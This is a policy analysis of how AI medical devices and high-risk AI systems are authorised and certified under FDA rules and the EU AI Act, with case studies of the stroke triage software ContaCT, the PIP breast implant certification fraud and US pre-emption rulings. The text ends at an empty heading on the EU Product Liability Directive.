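In February 2018 the FDA let Viz.AI sell ContaCT, software that examines CT angiograms (scans of the blood vessels) for a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries. The agency's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology*, shows that much depended on the wording of the claim.

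Viz.AI claimed only that ContaCT alerts a specialist to a suspicious scan, not that it diagnoses strokes. Radiologists still read every scan on the normal schedule, so they can look for a blockage that the software misses. A false alarm takes a little of a specialist's time. The FDA concluded that there were "no major risks". The same reasoning would not have supported a claim to diagnose, because a doctor who trusted a negative result might stop looking.

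To support the claim, the company ran a retrospective study of 300 past scans from two American sites. Neuroradiologists decided what each scan showed, and about half had a blockage. ContaCT flagged 87.8 per cent of the scans with a blockage and left 89.6 per cent of the others unflagged. Given the size of the study, the true rates could plausibly be as low as 81 and 84 per cent.

A hospital would see more false alarms than these figures suggest, because blockages are rarer there than in the study. If 100 of every 1,000 scans showed a blockage, ContaCT would flag 88 of them and miss 12. It would also flag about 94 of the 900 scans without a blockage, so more than half of its alerts would be false. Viz.AI compared the study results with minimum scores set in advance, but the public summary blacks out those scores.

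ContaCT's benefit was speed. In the 44 blockages it caught for which hospital records allowed a comparison, the software alerted a specialist after 7 minutes on average, against 59 minutes in ordinary practice. The FDA acknowledged that such a selective sample might be biased but thought the difference was too large for bias to explain. To connect speed with health, it relied on published research, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment adds 4.2 days of healthy life. If the full saving of roughly 51 minutes carried through to treatment, a patient would gain about seven months. Viz.AI did not have to show that the saving carries through, or that patients recover better in hospitals that use the software.

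The FDA approved ContaCT through the De Novo route, which opened the 510(k) route to later triage software with the same imaging use. 510k Database's *K223042 Viz LVO ContaCT* records that Viz.AI used the 510(k) route for a later version, which the FDA cleared in October 2022, 22 days after receiving the application.

By then the agency had reason to doubt that hospitals were using the software only for its stated purpose. Its 2018 summary had listed the risk that doctors would use the alerts for diagnosis, and the agency had relied on testing and labelling to control that risk. The FDA's letter *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (April 2022) warned that some clinicians might not know what such software was for. Not all of these products examine every artery, and a scan without an alert may still show a blockage. According to the letter, misuse could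 lead to missed diagnoses, injury or death. The FDA had judged the software safe on the assumption that a radiologist would always review the scan too, but it does not supervise radiologists.

### Approving updates in advance

A review covers one version of a device, and a company that wants to change the device significantly must usually apply again. This works better for a device that rarely changes, such as a scalpel, than for software that its maker could improve every month. Companies have mostly responded by selling "locked" software. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that AI devices on the market generally do not learn from new patients, although the technology would allow it.

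A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a set of future changes together with the original device. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses how the changes could affect the device's safety and effectiveness.

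A company that makes stroke software might plan to retrain it once a year on scans from new scanner models. In the plan, the company would state where the scans come from, how it will keep the test scans separate from the training scans, and what share of blockages the new version has to catch. If the new version passes, the company can release it without applying again. If the company wants the software to also detect bleeding, it has to apply again, because a plan does not cover new intended uses. A plan also does not allow the company to replace the model at will.

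Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* explains that the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the company had to check that the new version was no worse than the original for particular groups of patients.

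Under such a plan, the FDA approves the test method, and the company runs the test and judges the results itself. This is reasonable when the plan fixes the passing score and the test data beforehand, because the company then has little room to choose a test that favors its product. A vague plan would leave it much more room to do so. The EU's AI Act makes a similar exception for changes that a company has defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

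These plans also do not cover software that stays the same while the hospital around it changes. New scanners or different patients can slowly make a locked program less accurate without anyone modifying the device. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of harmful events cannot capture this kind of gradual decline.

### What evidence AI devices have behind them

The FDA had authorised 1,614 AI devices by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a cross-sectional study published that November. Of these, 1,553 (96.2 per cent) came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. About three-quarters are for radiology. Authorisations have risen from two a year before 2016 to about 279 a year since 2023.

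For the great majority, then, the law required equivalence to an earlier product, not a trial. Windecker and colleagues read the public files of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. They found a report of a clinical study in 56 per cent of the files, an explicit statement that there had been none in 24 per cent, and neither in the rest. Only 53 files, or 6 per cent, described a prospective study, which follows patients forward from its start, and 12 of those studies were randomised. The true share may be higher, because half of the files that mentioned a study did not give its design.

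Other counts come out close to this:

- *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, a systematic review from November 2025, found prospective testing for 5 per cent of 717 radiology devices. For 8 per cent, the tests included a human working with the software, which is how hospitals actually use it.
- Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, had a language model read the FDA's summaries for 1,227 devices up to July 2025. It found prospective testing in about 10 per cent, a share that has hardly changed over the years. When people checked a sample, about one in five of its "prospective" labels was wrong.
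- *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a census from August 2026, gives its main result in its title. It searched for published studies automatically and may have missed some, though hardly enough to change the picture.

Li and colleagues found that the share of summaries describing tests at more than one site rose from 20 per cent to over 50. This is one area of progress, because a program that works at several hospitals is more likely to work at another.

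Retrospective tests are still a cheap and sound way to measure how accurately software reads scans, but they cannot show what doctors do with the alerts, which was the problem with the stroke software.

### Recalls

Makers sometimes recall a device after release, correcting or withdrawing it because it is faulty. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Forty-three per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical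 specialty.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed each of the earlier study's 903 devices from authorisation to its recall or to August 2024.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| File does not say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
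| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Clinical testing may well reduce recalls, but we can't tell from these data by how much. The first three rows seem to show that clinical studies prevent recalls, while the last two make the effect less clear. Hardware can break for reasons unrelated to AI, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this. When Ren and colleagues did, the difference between devices with and without a clinical study shrank. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7 per cent chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9 per cent without one. Both estimates are based on only 43 recalls, so they could be several times too high or too low.

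Usage problems were the most common type among the 43 recalled devices, affecting 12 of them. These included cases in which people did not use the software as its maker expected. A review of the maker's stated use is least able to prevent such failures.

### The boundary the FDA moved in January 2026

These rules apply only to products that count as devices. In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents to let more software go without review. These documents describe how the FDA interprets and enforces the law, but they are not legally binding.

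The first covers clinical decision support software. Under the 2016 law, such software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results, and must support a professional's decision without replacing it. The professional must also be able to review the reasons for its advice and so not rely mainly on the software. In 2022 the FDA interpreted the third condition as ruling out software that gives one answer instead of a list, or that calculates a patient's risk of a disease. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

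The FDA now lets a program reach doctors without review if it estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if it predicts a heart attack within 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency does not say where it draws the line between the two. ContaCT is still a device because it analyzes images. A triage tool for the man with chest pain would also be a device, since the exemption does not cover advice to patients or urgent decisions.

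The second document covers wellness products. In 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP that its wristband counted as a medical device because it estimated blood pressure, which the agency considered inseparable from diagnosing high or low blood pressure. The FDA now accepts wristbands that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin, if the maker offers them only for wellness and does not present them as a substitute for an authorised device. Figures that look like clinical readings need validation, but the company's own testing is enough. The FDA adds that coverage under this policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

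The agency made both changes without asking for public comment. In the same week it withdrew a 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports.

The wellness change arguably respects users. People who buy a wristband take the risk themselves, and a rough blood pressure trend is information about their own bodies. If Flanigan's view of medicines applies here, adults should not need a regulator's permission to have that information. The old policy was also uneven. Gonzalez and Newberger recall that large companies sold heart-rate monitors without review, while the FDA told smaller, more cautious companies that asked first that similar products were devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the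 Senate health committee, thought the 2022 conditions for decision support software went beyond the law and held back useful tools. According to Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* (2026), FDA commissioner Martin Makary defended the changes by saying that companies and investors want predictability.

But the new policy discourages companies from telling a wristband's owner what a reading means. A wellness product may suggest that seeing a professional could help, but if it names a disease or calls a reading abnormal, it counts as a device. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people. A falsely normal reading may do more harm, since it prompts no message and may persuade someone with high blood pressure to skip a proper test.

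The appeal to choice is even weaker for decision support, because the patient does not choose the software and may never hear of it. The patient depends on the doctor to question the software's advice, which the doctor can do only with some idea of how it works and how often it is wrong. The FDA recommends that companies supply a summary of their methods, data and study results, but the agency does not check it before doctors start using the product. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies and think the FDA has sometimes been too strict, still worry that badly validated risk scores could harm patients. Requiring companies to publish tested accuracy would meet much of this objection without bringing back the veto, but neither document requires this.

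## How the EU AI Act certifies high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act extends the method of European medical device law to uses that no product regulator previously checked, such as ranking job applicants and scoring exams. A notified body reviews most medical software, but the makers of most other high-risk AI systems will review their own products.

### Which systems are high-risk

Classification starts from the purpose the provider specifies, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can become high-risk.

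One way an AI system can count as high-risk is through the older product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which cover goods such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Stroke software like ContaCT would probably qualify, as would an app for the man with chest pain if its maker sold it for triage.

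A system can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers as examples. A general assistant normally falls outside both lists if its maker doesn't offer it for any of these purposes. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do not use this procedure.

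A provider can also decide that its Annex III system is not high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. The provider has to write down its reasons and register the system before selling it. Authorities can ask to see the reasons, but nobody has to approve them. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a program that ranks job applicants by their predicted performance is high-risk, while one that only converts CVs to a common format probably isn't.

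### What the maker has to show

Conformity assessment is the process of showing whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, according to the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must look for risks and reduce them, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, give employers proper instructions, and ensure a person can oversee the software. The software must also be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level. The company also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

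The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of these requirements. Suppose the company tests its software on past applications and finds that it shortlists 20 per cent of well-qualified men and 17 per cent of equally qualified women. For every 1,000 such women who apply, 30 miss the shortlist because of the gap. The Act requires the company to look for such bias and take measures against it, but does not specify whether a gap of three percentage points is small enough. Who decides that depends on the type of system.

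### Internal control or a notified body

The European Commission's *Article 43* contains the rules on who carries out the assessment. The table gives the dates that legislators set in 2026.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards applied in full | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses | 2 December 2027 |
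| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| All other Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit and exams | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance, and nobody outside the company has to read the technical documentation before the product goes on sale. The Act calls this internal control. *Annex VI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to verify that its quality management system meets the Act, examine the technical documentation to judge whether the product does too, and verify that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation.

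In the hiring example, the company that wrote the software also decides that a three-point gap is acceptable. The employer who buys the software relies on that decision, and so does every applicant, though applicants have no say in the purchase. The people who assessed the software may well be experts, but they work for the seller. Even the 510(k) route for American medical devices requires someone outside the company to review the results before sale.

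According to the Act's recitals, professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, where the risks are different, so the Act limits outside assessment of other systems, at least for an initial phase. The company also knows its software best, which is a reason to let it do the assessment. But closing the gap between men and women would cost the company money, and critics saw this conflict of interest in the draft Act.

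The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without new legislation. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies could handle the work. Internal control is not yet compulsory for anyone, so the Commission has no record to judge it by.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, where necessary with full access to the training, validation and test data. It can require further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, the body must run its own. As a last resort, it can request access to the trained model. It then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.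 After certification, the body carries out periodic audits, and the provider must let auditors onto its premises.

The provider chooses the notified body, as device makers do. If a biometric system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, a public supervisory authority assesses it instead.

### The declaration, the mark and later changes

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the product's compliance, and adds the CE mark. The mark is the provider's own statement under either procedure. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so a well-informed employer can tell which procedure the provider used. A job applicant will probably never see the mark. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) also covers a derogation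 that lets an authority temporarily allow a system that has not completed its assessment, in exceptional cases.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act's text, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines this as a change after release that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the company that sells the hiring software starts selling it for choosing whom to dismiss, it has to repeat the procedure. If a customer makes such a change, the customer can legally become the provider. If the software keeps learning from new job applications, changes defined in advance do not require a new assessment.

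Many updates will fall between these cases. When a notified body has assessed the system, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment. Under internal control, the provider decides whether a change is substantial and, if so, assesses the new version itself.

### Harmonised standards

A company that has to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy needs to know what counts as appropriate. Since 1985, legislators have set the essential requirements in European product law and left standards organisations to work out the technical detail in harmonised standards.

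The standards for the AI Act are written by CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, began work in 2021. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has asked for standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

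Following a standard is voluntary, but it brings a legal advantage called a presumption of conformity. Once the Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system that meets the standard also meets the Act's requirements, though only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). An authority that doubts the system has to prove that it falls short. A company that doesn't follow the standards has to show that its product complies without the presumption, so most companies will probably follow them.

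A standard for the hiring software could specify how to measure the gap in results between men and women and how many applications to test. If it also set a maximum gap, a technical committee would have chosen the acceptable level of risk for job applicants across the EU. If it only required the seller to choose a limit and document it, the seller would make that decision instead.

Standards also affect who checks a biometric system. Until they exist, a notified body must assess it. Once a full set exists, a maker that applies all of it may instead assess the system itself, which the Act calls internal control. Biometric systems could therefore face less independent scrutiny after the standards are finished than before. This is risky unless the standards are so precise that anyone who applied them would get the same result.

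### The complaint about private standard-setting

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, took the issue to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to the European Commission's summary in its reply to the inquiry, the group bases its argument on two rulings by the EU's highest court. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in free access to them. The group concludes that the people who write such standards should work in the open. In its view, a few large companies dominate the writing of the AI standards, and the public cannot find out whom the experts work for.

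The Commission confirmed much of the complaint about secrecy. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations and for minutes, the Commission said it had neither. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Working documents are confidential, and the code of conduct generally forbids participants to reveal who else took part. The Commission argues that the court's ruling on access covers finished standards cited in the Official Journal, not drafts or minutes.

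Public officials check the standards. Seven of them observe the drafting committee without a vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Before citing a standard, the Commission will assess whether it guarantees the level of protection the law requires. Parliament and member states can object even after that. Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if suitable standards are missing.

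This check is better at catching a badly written standard than a lenient one. The Commission's checklist includes whether a standard is clear, whether its tests are reproducible and whether it agrees with the legislation. An official can compare a draft with the law and see that it omits human oversight, but cannot determine from the word "appropriate" whether a three-point gap is too large. The Commission also accepts that it may not interfere in the technical content while the committee is drafting. If it dislikes a limit, it can refuse to cite the standard, but that would further delay standards that are already late.

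Another reply is that outsiders can take part. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry. Organisations representing consumers, trade unions, small businesses and environmental interests have seats, and the EU helps pay for their work. The small business organisation chairs the working group for the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. According to a questionnaire from March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee's experts.

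That figure is hard to check, because the Commission has no official statistics on who the experts represent. A head count is also a poor measure of influence. The Commission reports that civil society organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process, which large companies can more easily bear.

The last reply is that turning legal requirements into specifications takes people who know how AI systems work, and many of them work in industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards. These are good reasons to let industry experts write the tests, but not to let them choose the acceptable level of risk. The committee could leave that choice to elected legislators or to a public body that has to explain its decision.

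The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2025) reports that the Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission. That outcome does not settle whether a private committee should be choosing acceptable risk levels.

### Late standards and new dates

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026. It covers quality management systems, so it deals with a company's procedures and not with how accurate or fair a product must be. The others were still in development. A published standard creates a presumption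 of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed and cited it.

Many companies already use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to organise their work on AI. The European Commission rejected it as a standard for quality management under the Act because its aims and its concept of "risk" differ from the Act's.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, the delay was needed because standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities.

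According to the Official Journal, which is authoritative, Parliament voted on this regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The regulation was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) confirms the June vote, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that 423 members voted in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstaining. The research service's briefing instead gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date.

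The regulation also moved machinery out of the main procedure and into the law on machines. It lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where a product law already protects people equally well. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

A grace period for existing products may matter more. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it may keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A company that launches its hiring software in November 2027 could sell that version to private employers for years. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid improving the product much.

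Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has postponed the requirements without fixing this. People affected by these systems have the opposite complaint, because they must wait another 16 months for protection that legislators had already agreed on. Companies could legally have met the original date without the missing standards, since internal control doesn't depend on them. But they would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, and for most Annex III systems no outsider would have checked the guess before sale.

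### A trial run with an emotion recognition system

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) tests what a self-assessment might look like, using RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's facial expressions and the film changes according to the emotions the software detects. The researchers, based in Graz, first examined EmoPy, the open-source software behind RIOT, with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that works like a long questionnaire. They found the catalogue well structured but slow and cumbersome. Because EmoPy no longer had active developers, they could record its faults but not repair them.

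For the second attempt, described in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the software so that they could change it. The Fraunhofer catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers assessed the first two but did not have time to examine other dimensions that also carried a medium risk in this setting.

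The rebuilt original did not pass. Its data contained too little information about people's race and age to show whether the model read some groups' faces less accurately than others'. The researchers added the missing information, improved the model and filled in the questionnaire again. The new version was more accurate and reliable, performed fairly across demographic groups and met the criteria in both dimensions. Technical tests along the way also exposed inconsistent performance and gaps in the documentation, some of which a paperwork review alone could have missed.

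The procedure led to a better product, which is modest evidence in favour of self-assessment. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the researchers wanted to learn about certification, had no sales to lose, and published their code so that others could check it. A company under pressure to launch might rate itself more generously on the same questionnaire. In this case, as under internal control, the people who improved the system also decided that it had passed.

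The result did not establish legal conformity, and Autischer and colleagues do not claim that it did. They covered only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, and covering the other four would not have been enough. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before legislators finished the Act, and it is not a harmonised standard, so meeting it brings no presumption of conformity. Emotion recognition is also among the biometric systems in Annex III, the only area where a maker needs a notified body while there are no harmonised standards. Under Article 43, no self-assessment of this system could therefore have been valid, whereas the hiring company could lawfully have signed its own declaration.

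## Who checks the certifier and who pays for its mistakes

A company that assesses its own hiring software has an obvious reason to pass it. An outside certifier doesn't sell the software, but it may have other reasons to be lenient. Deferring to an expert body's judgement is reasonable only if that body is competent enough to find a dangerous fault, independent enough to report it, and answerable if it fails to. Patients and job applicants can rarely check any of this themselves.

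### How certifiers fail

Private certifiers usually earn their fees from the firms they assess, and a strict certifier may lose clients to a more lenient one. Suppose a device maker pays its certifier €100,000 a year, and a tougher inspection adds a one-in-ten chance that the maker goes elsewhere. The tougher inspection then costs the certifier at least €10,000 in expected fees. If one such inspection in a thousand would uncover a serious fraud, the certifier gains financially from being tougher only if missing the fraud would cost it more than €10 million.

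Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make them more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

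A public regulator does not compete for clients, but it may depend on the industry for knowledge. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX airliner. Late in development, Boeing made one of the plane's flight-control programs much more powerful. After two crashes killed 346 people, a US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the program from the agency. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery. Officials who learn about a product mainly from its maker may never hear of risks that the maker overlooks or hides.

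Fear of blame makes public regulators too cautious, and the courts do little to correct this. American law largely protects federal agencies from lawsuits over decisions that involve policy judgement. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit by the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine, because they alleged that officials had licensed it without test data that the rules required. The family of a patient who dies while the FDA takes too long to approve a good drug has no comparable claim.

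### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold nearly a million silicone breast implants between 2001 and 2010. To sell them in the EU it needed certificates from a notified body, and it chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company.

TÜV checked PIP's procedures (its quality system) and later the implant's design file. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, TÜV approved the quality system in 1997, renewed that approval three times, and certified the design in March 2004. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports 13 inspections between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV announced all eight of its visits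 between 1998 and 2008 in advance and never had an implant examined.

The design file specified a silicone gel made by the company Nusil. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a cheap, unapproved gel. In 2004 it made about 20,000 implants without buying any Nusil gel. PIP deleted the other gel from its purchasing database but left the Nusil figures intact, the Cour de cassation notes, so anyone who compared them with production could have seen the gap. Employees hid the unapproved gel only when they heard that an audit was coming. The French court accepted that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, and that asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed it. EU law allowed unannounced visits but did not routinely require them.

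Inspectors from the French health agency discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP was in liquidation two weeks later. Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of victims at 400,000, mostly in Latin America. More than half of the 30,000 French women with PIP implants had them removed, and 7,500 of those had suffered a problem such as leaking gel, infection or inflammation. PIP's founder received a four-year prison sentence. Since the company had no money left, the women sought compensation from its certifier.

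French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and TÜV paid €5.8 million to 1,700 women. An appeal court then found that TÜV had met its obligations, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. In 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned that decision. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the court reasoned that TÜV should have investigated further because its auditors said they had checked PIP's raw-material records.

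The case went differently in Germany. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. It ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but must act on evidence that a device may break the rules. According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but whether they owe those people damages depends on national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) then held that certifiers may rely on the manufacturer's data, according to DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants*. In *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), the same court ruled that TÜV's contract with PIP gives patients no rights, but that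 other victims may sue the certifier for breaking rules that exist to protect them.

In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence again held TÜV liable. According to the court's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), it accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected claims from 6,205 others whose documents did not prove that they had the certified model. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports an award of €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total. Some women later won more after individual assessments, and Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) gives an average of €16,555 for a group of 13.

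In May 2023 the Cour de cassation made the finding against TÜV final but annulled the 2021 order on damages. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. A court in Lyon had to decide the damages again, 13 years after the fraud came to light.

In TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company replies that PIP deceived it too, as the criminal courts found, and that its job was to verify procedures, not to test implants. It has a point about the rules of the time, but the French and German outcomes differed partly because the courts accepted different facts. In Schmitt's case, in Germany, TÜV had never inspected the business records, so it had seen nothing suspicious. In France, its auditors had checked the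 purchasing department and were liable for missing the evidence there. An auditor who inspects less may therefore face less liability, which is a bad incentive for a body meant to protect patients.

EU medical device law now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. Notified bodies that assess AI will also risk being deceived, because a company could show its auditor one version of a model and serve its users another.

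### Suing the maker of a certified product

Injured people usually sue the maker rather than the certifier. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. This rule, called pre-emption, can block a lawsuit over a product that a federal agency has reviewed. For medical devices, a 1976 federal statute bars states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones, and a jury's verdict that a device was badly designed can count as such a requirement.

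| Supreme Court case | Product | Federal review | Could the patient sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) | Pacemaker | 510(k) clearance | Yes |
| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | Balloon catheter | Premarket approval | Only if the maker broke federal rules |
| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | Anti-nausea drug | New drug approval | Yes |

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed. The Supreme Court let her sue the manufacturer because the FDA had only found the device equivalent to earlier ones and had not required any particular design. This equivalence review, called a 510(k) review, took the agency about 20 hours on average at the time, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

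Charles Riegel was injured when a catheter burst in his coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The FDA had fully reviewed the device, and the maker could not change the design without permission, so the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that a jury could not require a different design. Justice Ginsburg dissented because she did not believe Congress had intended a law protecting patients from dangerous devices to take away their right to compensation.

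Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after a clinic injected the drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. Its maker, Wyeth, argued in its defense that the FDA had approved the warning label. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a drug company remains responsible for its label. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA, and it had not shown that the agency would have stopped it.

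The two device cases follow the principle that the more thoroughly the FDA has examined a design, the less a jury may reconsider it. Levine's case does not fit, since drug approval is at least as thorough as device approval. It came out differently mainly because Congress expressly barred state requirements for devices but not for drugs. A patient's right to a remedy therefore depends on which statute covers the product, even though the FDA decides for patients in both cases.

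Nearly all authorised AI medical devices came through the 510(k) route, so people they injure can generally still sue. Manufacturers of the few devices with premarket approval have much stronger protection from lawsuits. Anyone drafting an approval law for AI would have to choose between these two approaches, and a clause copied from device law could take away people's right to sue as well as their choice of product.

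### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

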